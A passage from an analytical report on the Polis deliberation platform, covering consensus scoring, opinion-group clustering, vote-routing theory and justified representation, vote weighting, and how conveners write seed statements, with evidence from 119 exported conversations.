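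Grossi objects on democratic grounds that imputation, whether it uses averages or predictions, attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. Better predictions would reduce the errors but would not answer this objection.

### How vote counts and extra groups change the consensus score

Polis calculates group-aware consensus from the votes people cast, not from imputed ones. Missing votes still affect it because each group's agreement rate is calculated by adding 1 to the agree votes and 2 to the total votes. Unanimous agreement therefore gives a rate of 6/7 after five votes and 51/52 after fifty. The table shows the scores of statements that nobody has opposed.

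| Agree votes in each group | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Adding groups lowers scores most for statements with few votes. Going from two groups to five lowers the score by 0.27 for the statement with five votes per group, but by only 0.05 for the one with fifty.

Votes from one group can't make up for missing votes from another. A statement with only agree votes, fifty from one group and two from the other, scores 51/52 × 3/4 = 0.74. Ten agree votes, five from each group, give almost the same score. A group that arrives late or votes little can therefore hold down the scores of statements it has no objection to.

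The Wilson confidence interval, which Lequeu and colleagues use, would show how much evidence lies behind a score. It runs from 57 to 100 per cent agreement after five unanimous votes, and from 93 to 100 per cent after fifty. These ranges assume that the voters are a random sample of their group. Routing and self-selection make that assumption doubtful, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

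An extra group can also change the ranking even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another agree with statement X, while 70 and 80 per cent agree with statement Y. With two groups, X scores 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and Y scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so X ranks higher. If the software then splits the second group into two halves with the same agreement rates, X falls to 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.34 and Y to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.45. Y now ranks higher because the split counts the second group's opinion twice, and that group agrees more with Y than with X.

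Scoring each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group avoids this problem. X gets 0.6 and Y gets 0.7, however many identical pieces the second group breaks into. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses this measure and also proposes a more flexible one, which weights each group's agreement by

e^(α(b − a)) × s^β

In this expression, a is the group's agreement rate, b is the lowest rate in any group and s is the group's size. With a very large α, only the least favourable group has influence, while a β above zero gives larger groups more weight. The measure works with any definition of groups, including clusters from Polis, but it doesn't correct a misleading grouping. In the example with landlords, the lowest rate for the deposit statement is 0.6 if the groups follow A and 0.3 if they follow B.

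### Recomputing the number of groups

Each time Polis updates a conversation, it starts from the axes and group centres of the last update, which saves computing time and keeps the map from shifting abruptly. According to Small and colleagues, it changes the number of groups only after a new number has come out best at least four times in a row.

The final groups can therefore depend on the order in which votes and statements arrived. Suppose the conversation about pets began with the three seeds on A, and the software found a group of dog people and a group of cat people. Many statements on B follow, making B by far the longer axis. K-means starts with one centre in the middle of the dog people and the other in the middle of the cat people. Everyone is still closer to their own group's centre, so nobody moves and k-means stops. A fresh start could find the split by B, which now fits much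 better. Real votes are less regular and would not always preserve the old groups, but a division that began with the seeds can persist in this way.

To see how much this matters in practice, Gelauff kept the other parameters fixed and clustered the final votes of 112 conversations from a fresh start. The number of groups stayed the same in 70 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in 9.

| Conversations with | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
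|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis (114 in all) | 85 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Recomputed by Gelauff (112 in all) | 70 | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Four or five groups appear in 8 per cent of the reported results and 24 per cent of the recomputed ones. Both calculations allow two to five groups, so neither can return a single group. If the participants did form a single group, most statements would have a small d in the formula m² − d², and their scores would be close to the square of overall support.

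The random starting point of the axes probably did not cause the differences. Gelauff tried six starting points for each of 180 conversations, and the groupings were identical in 97.8 per cent of cases. Yet the clusters that Polis had reported could not be reproduced from the exported data, which include the final state but not earlier states or update times. Gelauff also found several bugs in the code. It is therefore unclear how many of the 42 changes come from the software's reliance on earlier states rather than from other differences between the live system and the recomputation.

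Gelauff stresses that the recomputed numbers are not necessarily better. But they undermine claims such as "the public falls into two camps", and facilitators, journalists and researchers often begin their accounts of a conversation with the number of groups. Gelauff didn't compare the lists of bridging statements under the two calculations, so the effect on those lists is unknown. An additional group would lower every score and could reorder the list, as in the example of X and Y.

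### The automatic agree vote

Polis enters some of the votes in the matrix itself. When participants submit a statement, Polis records them as agreeing with it and never gives them the chance to vote on it, though they might have written it to test an opposing view or to find out what others think.

Gelauff tested the assumption by predicting how authors would have voted on their own statements. Each prediction was based on the author's votes on earlier statements and on how strongly other participants' votes on those statements correlated with their votes on the new one. The calculation required at least ten shared voters for each pair of statements and excluded the automatic votes. It produced a usable prediction for 6,980 of 14,105 participant statements. For 1,289 of those 6,980 (18.5 per cent), the predicted vote was "disagree".

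For comparison, Gelauff predicted the same authors' views on the next statement they voted on that someone else had written. In 3,725 pairs, predicted support was only 0.078 higher for their own statement (95 per cent interval 0.052 to 0.107). Authors do seem to favour what they write, but the method detects only a slight preference. This may be partly because it infers people's views from those of like-minded participants, so an author who differs from them on one point will appear to disagree with their own statement. The 18.5 per cent is therefore the share of automatic votes that are doubtful, but not necessarily false.

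In a conversation of median size, automatic votes make up only about 1 per cent of the data. They matter more for statements with few other votes. If the only vote on a statement is the author's automatic one, the author's group has an agreement rate of 2/3, and the score with two groups is 0.33, compared with 0.17 if the author had disagreed. The difference is minor once fifty people have voted, but a statement that routing seldom shows may never get that many votes.

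*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* reports that up to a third of the voters in a Polis dataset often respond to only one statement, in many cases their own. The seven-vote minimum generally keeps these voters out of the opinion groups, but it does not protect against the assumption when the author is more active.

### Other ways to find the groups

Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after a conversation closes, when they can clean the data and treat all the votes together. The *Red Dwarf* library makes this easier. It can load a conversation from its web address and apply the classic method, in whole or with parts replaced. Agora and Voxit, two platforms related to Polis, already use it to compute their groups.

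The library can also rebuild the vote matrix as it stood at a chosen time and start k-means from centres that the user supplies. These features would let a researcher replay a conversation and test how far the early votes influenced the final groups. The replay would be approximate, because the export doesn't record when Polis updated the groups or when the convener rejected each statement. Researchers also need to check how the votes are coded, because the Polis database stores agreement as −1, while the exported files use +1.

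The alternatives in *Red Dwarf* include PaCMAP and LocalMAP, which draw the map to keep people with similar votes close together rather than to show the directions with the most variance. HDBSCAN replaces k-means and looks for dense clumps of people. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and it can leave people unassigned, which would suit participants who voted too little to place or who share views with several groups.

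Grossi points out that principal component analysis was not designed for votes with only two values, and that k-means can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their position. K-means minimises the total squared distance, so the result can fit a few people poorly if it fits most people well. Fair clustering algorithms add guarantees for individuals or small groups. Grossi proposes research on them, but leaves open which notion of fairness a deliberation platform should adopt.

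These methods could change the number of groups and how they place people near the edges, but they use the same columns. In the conversation with three statements on A (dogs and cats) and one on B (landlords), two people who differ only on A have a squared distance of 12, and two who differ only on B have a squared distance of 4. A method that compares people by these distances will treat the disagreement on A as larger, unless someone reweights the statements or adds more on B.

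## What can be inferred from a few votes each: mathematical results

In Taiwan's conversation about Uber, the average participant voted on only about 5 per cent of the 197 statements. Computer scientists who study elections have studied how many votes a platform needs, and on which statements, before a short summary of the votes is trustworthy. The main results come from *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, by Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2023). They concern a short list of statements that represents the participants, rather than Polis' groups and consensus scores, but they apply to any platform where each person votes on only a few statements.

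### A list of statements as an elected committee

Choosing a few statements to summarise a conversation resembles electing a committee. The statements are the candidates, an agree vote counts as approval, and the list has k places. The obvious method, approval counting, selects the k statements with the most approvals. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues point out that if 51 per cent of participants agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, the first set can take every place, leaving nearly half the participants with nothing on the list that they support.

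A condition called justified representation rules this out. With n participants and k places, n/k people make up a fair share for one place. A list satisfies the condition if

for every group of at least n/k participants who all approve some statement in common, at least one member of the group approves a statement on the list.

With 400 participants and five places, any 80 people who agree on a statement form such a group. The condition covers every possible set of 80 people rather than clusters, so it doesn't depend on how many opinion groups the software reports or how it fills in missing votes. Duplicate statements don't matter either, because three versions of the same complaint about dogs give its supporters no larger claim than one version would.

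The condition depends on which statements exist. If nobody writes a statement about pet deposits, a shared view on them doesn't count as agreement, and a list that ignores the subject can still meet the condition.

The guarantee requires only one satisfied member per group, so of 80 people who agree on a statement, 79 could find nothing they like on the list. No more than 79 can be left out this way, because 80 dissatisfied people who agreed on a statement would themselves be a group, and the list would have to satisfy at least one of them. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the usual algorithms don't produce lists that most people dislike. A stronger version of the guarantee, extended justified representation, gives larger groups more. If a group has at least ℓ × n/k members who agree on ℓ statements,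 at least one of them must approve ℓ statements on the list. Duplicates do matter under this version, because two wordings of one opinion can take up two of a large group's places.

A representative list can be quite different from a list of bridging statements. Revel and colleagues give an example with six users and three places to fill, where the three comments with the highest bridging scores satisfy only two users. The other four users form two pairs, each large enough for a place (6/3 = 2), and each pair has a comment that both members approve. Revel and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the highest-scoring list among those that satisfy justified representation. On Remesh comments about campus protests, this improved representation without worsening the other measures of quality they tracked.

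### Why a schedule fixed in advance can miss a group

Suppose half the participants agree only with "Dogs are more loyal", and the other half agree only with "Cats require less care" and "Cats are quieter". A fair list of two statements must include the dog statement, because half the participants are entitled to one of the two places. But all three statements have 50 per cent approval, so anyone who knows only these totals has to guess. Two statements picked at random include the dog statement two times out of three.

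Votes from the same person on two of these statements would show whether the same people support both. Half the participants approve both cat statements, and nobody approves both the dog statement and a cat statement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* uses an example with this structure to show how hard it is to find such pairs of votes when the three statements are hidden among many others that nobody supports.

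Non-adaptive routing chooses, before anyone votes, which sets of statements to show. Polis' equal draw, in use until 2018, worked this way. A conversation with m statements has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 statements. If a schedule covers one pair in 18, the chance that it includes any of the three useful pairs is at most 3/18, or 1/6. If it includes none, a guess succeeds with probability 2/3, so the overall chance of a fair list is at most 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6. A guess is less likely to succeed when there are more cat statements. With one dog statement and 39 about cats, two random picks include the dog statement 5 per cent of the time.

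Longer sessions help, but a person who votes on 20 statements still covers only 190 pairs, so covering every pair among 1,000 statements takes at least 2,629 people. Each pair would then have votes from only one or two people, too few to show much about the population.

In the general proof, each query shows one set of at most t statements. The proof makes the task easier by assuming that each query reveals how the whole population would vote on that set. Even so, non-adaptive routing needs Ω(m²) queries, meaning at least some constant times m², for any list of two or more statements. With fewer queries, an unfavourable example can make the chance of a fair list arbitrarily small. The bound is higher for longer lists, because larger sets of statements can look identical until somebody votes on three or more of them together.

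| Routing | Places on the list | Queries needed as m grows | Effect of going from 1,000 to 2,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 2 or more | at least of order m² | 4 times as many |
| Non-adaptive | 6 or more | at least of order m³ | 8 times as many |
| Non-adaptive | 72 or more | at least of order m¹¹ | 2,048 times as many |
| Adaptive | Fewer than t | at most of order m log m | 2.2 times as many |

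The bound of m¹¹ is the most striking result but the least relevant to a convener. The relevant bounds for a list short enough that people would read it are m² and m³. For a list of 72 statements, the proof of the m¹¹ bound shows only that routing with too few queries fails about once in 73 attempts. The failure rate it establishes reaches one half only for lists of several thousand statements.

These results are also worst-case. They show that any fixed schedule can fail for some patterns of opinion, but they don't show how often such patterns occur in real conversations.

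### How adaptive routing finds a fair list

In the example with dogs and cats, a little adaptivity is enough. Fifty sets of 20 statements cover all 1,000 once. The three statements with 50 per cent approval stand out, and the software can then show them together to new participants.

The general algorithm adapts an older method, proportional approval voting, which scores a whole list instead of single statements:

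score = average over all participants of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a)

Here a is the number of statements on the list that a participant approves. The first adds 1 to the participant's score, the second 1/2 and the fifth 1/5. A statement therefore gains most from the support of people who approve few or none of the statements already on the list.

The algorithm starts with any list of k statements. It shows each new participant these k statements and t − k others, where t is the number of votes per person. With 100 statements, a list of five and 20 votes per person, seven different sets cover all 95 others. The algorithm shows each set to enough people to estimate how much each outside statement would add to the score. It adds the statement that would raise the score most, drops the one whose removal lowers the score least, and repeats the process with new participants. It stops when no outside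 statement would add as much as 1/k.

If the current list holds the two cat statements, half the participants approve both and half approve neither, so the score is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Replacing one of them with the dog statement raises the score to 1, because everyone now approves one statement on the list. The algorithm makes this swap even though all three statements are equally popular.

The result is fair because of the stopping rule. Suppose a group of n/k people all approve a statement that isn't on the list, and none of them approves any statement on the list. Adding that statement would raise the score by at least 1/k. So if no statement can raise the score by that much, no such group exists.

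With votes from real individuals, the algorithm needs at most O(mk⁶ log k log m) participants. For a fixed list length k, that grows as m log m, which is close to linear in the number of statements m. But the constant is so large that for 100 statements, a list of five, 20 votes per person and 95 per cent certainty, the full formula gives more than two billion participants. With a weaker guarantee, which protects groups only if they are a third larger than a fair share, it still gives more than 80 million. A convener can use the theorem to see how the number of participants grows with the number of statements, but not to decide how many people to recruit.

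Halpern, Kehne and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. It keeps old votes after a swap, and swaps statements as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For every outside statement, it calculates the highest gain still plausible given the votes so far, then shows the statements with the highest values. A statement can rank high because people support it or because few have voted on it. Polis' priority formula also favours popular and new statements, but it doesn't account for whether a statement's supporters already have other statements they agree with.

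The same paper mentions an advantage of fixed schedules over adaptive routing, which is that no voter can influence what others see. Under adaptive routing, early voters help choose the statements that later voters respond to. The proof assumes that each participant is a random draw from the population, so early and late voters don't differ systematically. This assumption fails if, for example, members of a dog owners' club vote first. The simpler algorithm could recover, because it collects new votes on every statement after each swap. The faster one reuses the club's votes and might take longer to recover. Grossi considers it an open research question to what extent democratic platforms need such adaptivity and can implement it.

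### The test on 13 Polis datasets

Because the guarantee requires so many people, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues tested the algorithms on 13 Polis datasets with 31 to 1,719 statements. Each run used 87 to 1,000 participants and 20 votes from each participant. They tested lists of five, seven and ten statements for each dataset, which made 39 problems, and ran each problem ten times with different random choices.

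Checking directly whether a list satisfies extended justified representation would take too much computation, so a simpler test was used. A list passed if no further statement would raise its score by more than 1/k. Passing proves that the list satisfies the condition, but a list that fails may still satisfy it.

The faster algorithm passed in 83 per cent of cases. Its other lists came fairly close, since no additional statement would have raised the score by more than 1.33/k. Approval counting failed in 38 per cent of cases, even though it had everyone's votes on every statement. The simpler adaptive algorithm also failed often, because there were too few participants.

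Another test combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. About a quarter of the voters approved of at most one of the ten comments chosen by approval counting. The proportional method, given all the votes, reduced this share to less than a tenth.

These results are good evidence that the way a platform counts votes matters, but weaker evidence about routing. Approval counting did worse than the faster algorithm despite having more votes, so its problem was the counting rule. The experiment didn't combine the proportional score with an equal draw or with Polis' lottery, so it doesn't establish how much of the success came from showing the right statements.

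The test also treated predicted votes as people's real opinions, because the original votes were incomplete. Lequeu and colleagues found that similar predictions can distort approval rates and groups. A live platform running the algorithm would ask people directly, but their real opinions may be less regular than predicted ones.

The researchers removed every statement that more than 60 per cent of participants approved, because a few nearly universal statements would have made the test too easy. The removed statements are the kind people look for in a Polis report. With two groups of equal size, a statement with 60 per cent support overall can have a group-aware consensus of at most 0.6² = 0.36. The test therefore provides little evidence about finding bridging statements.

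Real participants are also less reliable than simulated ones. Many leave after six votes or fewer, which isn't enough to finish a list of ten, let alone judge the alternatives. The proof also assumes that all statements exist from the start. Participants can add more, but the guarantee doesn't cover a late statement if too few people are left to vote on it. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* suggests a deadline for submissions, which some Polis conversations have had. It also suggests that a platform could keep its existing routing and let the new algorithm choose only some of the statements each person sees, or all the statements for some of the people.

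### Covering as many people as possible

Proportional lists give large groups more places. A list can instead aim for coverage, which means giving as many people as possible at least one statement they approve. Suppose 90 dog people approve two statements about dogs, 10 cat people approve one about cats, and the list has two places. The proportional score favours the two dog statements, with a total of 90 × 1.5 = 135 against 90 + 10 = 100 for one of each. One of each gives better coverage, because it reaches all 100 people instead of 90.

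*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, by Lindeboom, Brehm and colleagues (2025), studies this second aim, which it calls diversity. It argues that people trust a process more when they can see that the summary takes their input into account. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (2026) similarly argues that, during the deliberation itself, people should encounter diverse proposals, not only the best or most popular ones.

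Finding the list with the best coverage is computationally hard even when every vote is known. A simple "greedy" method repeatedly adds the statement that covers the most people not yet covered, and it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. Lindeboom and colleagues show that, to approach this level with incomplete votes, non-adaptive routing needs at least on the order of m² votes, where m is the number of statements, while adaptive routing needs on the order of m, apart from logarithmic factors. They count single votes, whereas Halpern, Kehne and colleagues count sets of statements shown to one person, so the raw numbers aren't comparable. In the Polis data they examined, the number of statements grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants, so collecting on the order of m² votes is similar to asking every participant about every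 statement.

The constants are again large. Suppose there are 1,000 statements and eight places, each person sees sets of 20, and the organisers want to be 95 per cent sure of reaching 85 per cent of the greedy guarantee, which is about 54 per cent of the best possible coverage. The paper says this takes 432,920 votes. Its own formula gives

8 rounds × 83 sets × 20 statements × 326 people = 4,329,280 votes

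so the published figure appears to have lost a digit. At 20 votes each, the total requires 216,464 participants. In any conversation with fewer than 4,330 people, a complete vote matrix would contain fewer votes than the guarantee demands.

The methods performed much better in practice. Lindeboom and colleagues tested them on 18 Polis datasets, with the missing votes filled in artificially, and on 100 synthetic datasets. When each person answered on average one set of 20 statements, the lists achieved 85 to 95 per cent of the coverage reached with complete votes. On the Polis data with complete votes, the better of their two methods covered on average 6.3 per cent more people than approval counting and 8.6 per cent more than a proportional method.

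The simulation also included mistakes, since people who answer many questions may become careless. When one answer in ten was wrong and each person answered one set, coverage fell to between 70 and 80 per cent of the level with complete and accurate votes. With five sets each, it was between 85 and 95 per cent. But five sets are 100 votes, about three times what the median participant in Gelauff's collection cast. The error rate was also the same however many questions people answered, so the simulation didn't test whether fatigue would cancel the benefit of answering more sets.

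### What small sets cannot reveal

Some questions cannot be answered if each person considers only part of the list, however many people take part. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024) proved this for rankings in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*. Suppose half of one population ranks dogs first, rabbits second and cats third, and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second population, half rank rabbits first, dogs second and cats third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Any comparison of two animals splits both populations evenly, so no number of votes on pairs can reveal that nobody in the first population ranks rabbits first, while half of the second does.

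The same is true for larger sets. Even if a platform knew how the whole population ranked every set that leaves out one option, it couldn't reliably identify the option with the most first places. In the worst case it could do no better than choose at random. The result also holds for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every other option ranked below it, needs only comparisons of pairs. The score on All Our Ideas measures essentially the same thing, so the site's practice of asking people to choose between pairs is well suited to its ranking.

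Agree and disagree votes have a similar limit. If a platform kept only the approval rate of each statement, no number of votes would guarantee justified representation, because the dog and cat statements from the earlier example would still be indistinguishable. An open dataset therefore needs to show which votes came from the same person.

Assumptions about how opinions are related can reduce the number of votes needed. If people approve the statements closest to them in some space of opinions, a person's answer about one statement helps predict their answers about nearby ones. *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2026) proves that, under such a model, the number of questions per person need not grow with the number of statements. However, the proof relies on more informative questions than Polis' three buttons provide. One such question, from *Multiwinner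 Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025), is whether everything a person approves lies within a given interval. Polis' map isn't a safe basis for such a model either, because its two axes can leave out most of the variance, as they did in the conversation about Uber.

### Weighting votes by the chance of being shown

All these proofs assume that the software chooses participants at random for each set of statements. A statement's raw agreement rate can mislead when routing or timing gives some people a better chance of seeing it than others. Suppose 100 people take part early and 100 late. If 80 early participants vote on a statement and 40 per cent of them agree, while 20 late participants vote on it and 80 per cent of them agree, the raw agreement rate is (32 + 16) / 100, or 48 per cent.

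Yet the two halves of the conversation are the same size. If the people who saw the statement are typical of their half, overall agreement is (40 + 80)/2 = 60 per cent. Weighting corrects the total by dividing each vote by the voter's chance of being shown the statement:

weighted agreement = sum of (1 / chance) over agree votes ÷ sum of (1 / chance) over all votes

Early participants had a chance of 0.8, so each of their votes counts as 1.25. Late participants had a chance of 0.2, so each of their votes counts as 5. The weighted agreements total 32 × 1.25 + 16 × 5 = 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) traces the method to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson.

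Group-aware consensus avoids this bias if the early and late participants form separate opinion groups. The groups' agreement rates are then 0.4 and 0.8, and the score is about 0.32 however many people from each group voted. But if each group contains both early and late participants, its agreement rate has the same bias as the overall rate, and a convener would have to weight the votes within each group to correct it.

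Large weights make the result unstable, as *Demystifying Double Robustness* warns. If only two late participants had seen the statement, each of their votes would count as 50, and one changed vote would move the overall estimate by 25 percentage points. If no late participant could have seen it, there would be no late votes to weight. Weighting can estimate agreement only among people who had some chance of seeing a statement, which excludes anyone who left before it was written. Gelauff reports that participants had access to less than half of the statements their conversations generated.

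It also can't correct for who opened the link in the first place. Pollsters often estimate people's chances of taking part from characteristics such as age. According to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), the main danger is that the recorded characteristics may not fully explain who took part. Routing is easier to correct because the software sets the odds of showing each statement. On Agora, participants choose which statements to vote on, so the odds of their voting on each one would have to be estimated too.

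In Polis, a participant's chance of seeing a statement builds up over many draws. If a statement has a 2 per cent chance in each of 28 draws, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁸, or 43 per cent, so a vote on it would be weighted by 1/0.43, or about 2.3. In practice, the odds change after every vote, and people may leave because of what they have just read. An analyst therefore needs a log of every draw, with an anonymous participant number, the time, the statement shown, the statements that were available and their weights. The log should also record whether the participant voted or left, when the convener approved or rejected each statement, and whether settings such as showing seeds first were on. Polis' exports don't include this log, so a convener who wants to weight the votes has to arrange for one before the conversation opens.

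## How conveners seed and moderate: what 119 conversations show

Polis's exports list every statement with its author, arrival time and votes, and whether the convener rejected it, so researchers can use them to study what conveners do in practice. The broadest evidence comes from Gelauff, who collected exports from as many conversations as possible.

No public index of Polis conversations exists, because anyone can host the software. Gelauff searched the web and digital archives for mentions of Polis and for pages that resembled a conversation, and found 329 sets of exported files. Gelauff then removed duplicates, demonstrations and one nearly empty file, and added a conversation published as a spreadsheet, which left 271 conversations with 8.6 million votes.

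Most of the analysis covers 119 of these conversations. Gelauff left out 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, and eight for other reasons, such as doubts about the votes. The 119 still contain four-fifths of all the votes.

The search could find only conversations whose conveners had made the data available, so the 119 are not a random sample of Polis conversations. One Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of them, so its habits strongly affect any average. Aufstehen's conversation alone supplies 31 per cent of the votes in the analysis. Figures that pool all votes or statements can therefore differ sharply from those for a typical conversation.

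### What conveners write, and why

Gelauff counts a statement as an opening seed if the convener added it before anyone had voted on somebody else's statement. The median conversation had 23 opening seeds, and the middle half had between 16 and 32. Only one conversation had none.

By the end, opening seeds made up 17.6 per cent of the statements in the median conversation, and between 4 and 32 per cent in the middle half of conversations. This share depends largely on how much participants write. Twenty-three seeds are 27 per cent of a list of 85 statements but 11 per cent of a list of 208. The totals appear to include rejected statements, so seeds probably make up a larger share of the statements people can vote on.

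Conveners need seeds because most participants only vote. The Computational Democracy Project reports about ten voters for every person who submits a statement, and in Gelauff's data 15.8 per cent of participants submitted one. Tutorials often suggest 10 to 15 diverse seeds, but the typical convener writes considerably more.

Facilitators disagree about how much the seeds should cover. Polis recommends representing both sides. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a set of notes from years of helping people run conversations, favors leaving gaps that participants will want to fill. According to the notes, seeds show participants what tone and subjects are acceptable, so a few silly or informal ones show them that they can be informal too. Starting seeds with "I feel" or "I believe" helps people who have an opinion but don't consider themselves experts. This advice comes from experience, and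 the notes don't include measurements of its effects.

DEMDIS plans its seeds more systematically, using a template called *Príprava Polis diskusie* ("Preparing a Polis discussion"). The convener first writes down how participants are likely to split and where they might find consensus. The convener then brainstorms seeds and sorts up to 30 of them into a table with columns headed "for", "against" and "consensus" and rows for the status quo, values, areas of discussion and solutions.

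A plan like this gives each expected camp something to agree with and makes the expected division easy for the software to find. If the final report shows the same division, the convener has learned that people do disagree along the expected lines. But the report can't show that this dispute matters more to them than one the convener didn't think of.

Covering many subjects can also produce consensus statements that have little to do with each other. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one experiment. He could see no substantive connection between the statements that Polis had identified as consensus. This is one convener's experience, but any list sorted by votes alone can bring together unrelated points. A convener can reduce the problem by seeding a narrower subject, but this leaves more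 out.

### Drafts from meetings, news reports and language models

Some conveners base their seeds on earlier discussions. The organisers of a Canadian consultation on electoral reform took theirs from MPs' reports on town hall meetings, according to mydem0cracy.ca's *Methodology*. They invited visitors to add a statement only after the visitors had responded to all the existing ones, including the seeds.

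Austria's citizens' climate council, the Klimarat, wrote its own seeds in 2022. Paice and Rausch describe how they connected this assembly of 84 people to five public Polis conversations in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*. The organisers asked members to draft about 20 seeds on each of five topics, including energy and housing. Members included both ideas they were fairly sure of and more controversial ones, and the organisers lightly edited the wording. Many members expected feedback on their own proposals rather than new ideas from the public, which may have affected what they wrote.

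Language models could let conveners draw on much more material. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) presents a method for drafting survey statements from news coverage. DRI stands for Deliberative Reason Index, a measure of whether people who agree about the considerations behind an issue also agree about what to do. Software sorts news paragraphs by political leaning and by how closely their meaning matches the definition of each category. GPT-4o then writes short statements from these paragraphs. Its instructions call for neutral, concise and representative wording and include good and bad examples, and it can consult about 650 statements from earlier surveys. The sorting did not separate the categories well, as the 50,000 best-matching paragraphs for each category overlapped by about 80 per cent.

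The method is for fixed questionnaires, so it doesn't show how well model-drafted seeds would work on Polis. Seeds based on news coverage would probably reflect the disputes that journalists choose to report. Telling the model to be neutral might also produce statements that nearly everyone agrees with, which would give the software little information for grouping participants.

Evidence from Polis conversations is scarce. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, organisers used a language model at a later stage. Google Cloud reports that its Gemini model sorted residents' roughly 4,000 ideas into topics. A convener could test model-drafted seeds by mixing them at random with human-written ones and comparing how often participants agree, disagree and pass.

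### Why seeds meet more disagreement

Gelauff compared how often statements won majority agreement, counting only those with at least seven votes from people other than the author.

| Statements | Share with majority agreement |
|---|---|
| Opening seeds | 70.1% |
| Seeds added during the conversation | 81.6% |
| Approved participant statements | 84.2% |

The difference also appears in individual votes. Participants disagreed in 29.4 per cent of their votes on opening seeds, compared with 17.0 per cent of their votes on participant statements.

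One possible explanation is that conveners write seeds they expect many people to reject, which is almost unavoidable when the seeds cover both sides. If a convener fills DEMDIS's three columns evenly and most participants favour one side, a majority will agree with the seeds for that side and the consensus seeds, but not with the seeds for the other side. Two-thirds of the seeds then have majority agreement, close to the 70.1 per cent that Gelauff found.

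Fewer opposing seeds would be enough to explain the gap. Suppose some seeds come in opposing pairs, exactly one seed in each pair wins a majority, and all the other seeds do as well as participant statements. The overall rate falls to 70.1 per cent if 41 per cent of the seeds belong to pairs, which is about five pairs in a typical set of 23. Researchers could check how common such pairs are by reading the seeds in the exports.

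Participants may also tailor their statements to what others will like. Gelauff suggests that people who see many agreeable statements may feel pressure to phrase their own the same way. Even without that pressure, people who want their statements to succeed have a reason to do this, and those who favour unpopular positions may not submit them at all.

Routing could contribute too, because the priority formula gives higher priority to statements that people agree with. Suppose 80 per cent of participants agree with one statement, 20 per cent agree with another, and nobody passes. If both statements get the same number of votes, half of all votes are disagreements. If the popular statement gets four times as many votes as the other, disagreements fall to 32 per cent of the total, although nobody's opinion has changed. This affects opening seeds less, especially when Polis shows them first.

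Routing has less influence on the share of statements with majority agreement, since each statement counts once however many votes it has. Routing could still raise the share by keeping unpopular statements below the minimum number of votes needed to be counted. But when Gelauff varied that minimum for all statements together, the share rose only from 80.2 per cent with a minimum of one vote to 83.6 per cent with a minimum of fifty. The exclusion of unpopular statements therefore seems unlikely to explain a gap of 14 percentage points.

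Moderation also affects the comparison, because the figure for participants leaves out statements that the convener rejected. Gelauff found 1,212 rejected statements with at least ten votes from other people. Even if only half of them had majority agreement, adding them to the roughly 14,000 approved ones would lower the participants' rate from 84.2 to about 81.5 per cent. The effect could be larger if conveners also removed many unpopular statements before anyone voted, but nobody can measure support for those.

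In 61 per cent of conversations, the convener added seeds after voting had begun, with a median of nine. One conversation added 1,247, which make up half of the data on these later seeds. Even when that conversation is excluded, later seeds have a higher rate of majority agreement than opening seeds, at 77.1 per cent compared with 70.1 per cent. This may be because conveners no longer need to cover both sides once the conversation is under way, or because they have learned what participants support.

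The data can't show how much each explanation contributes, because opening seeds differ from participant statements in author, purpose, timing and audience all at once, and no convener assigned any of these at random. If routing causes much of the gap, the gap should be smaller in conversations from the months when Polis drew all statements with equal probability. Gelauff hasn't yet made this comparison.

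### How seeds define the groups

Whatever the cause, the higher disagreement with seeds affects the results. If nobody passed, a seed with 29.4 per cent disagreement would have a variance of 0.83 in the vote matrix, and a participant statement with 17.0 per cent would have 0.56. A typical seed can therefore separate people more on the map. If support were also the same in two groups, the group-aware consensus scores would be 0.50 for the seed and 0.69 for the participant statement. A reader of the report could conclude that the public had found common ground on its own, when the convener had deliberately written the divisive statements.

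The Klimarat's conversation about housing shows how prominent a few seeds can become. Participants added 611 statements to the roughly 20 seeds. Polis found one group of 904 people who mostly favoured strong climate measures and another of 357 who were more sceptical. Of the six statements that Paice and Rausch list as characteristic of these groups, four were seeds, including one about accepting radical measures that would change the voter's way of life. In the larger group, 76 per cent agreed with it, while 71 per cent of the smaller group disagreed.

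Most of the vocabulary the report used to describe the groups came from the seeds, but this doesn't prove that other seeds would have produced different groups. A similar division appeared in all five conversations, and the two remaining statements on the list, including one about Austria as a global role model, came from participants.

Participants could also tell which statements were seeds, because the organisers put "Climate Council:" in front of each one after newspapers and council members' friends had trouble finding the seeds. Paice and Rausch acknowledge that this introduced bias, since people might vote according to their opinion of the council. Several Austrian politicians had already accused the council of being under the Green Party's influence.

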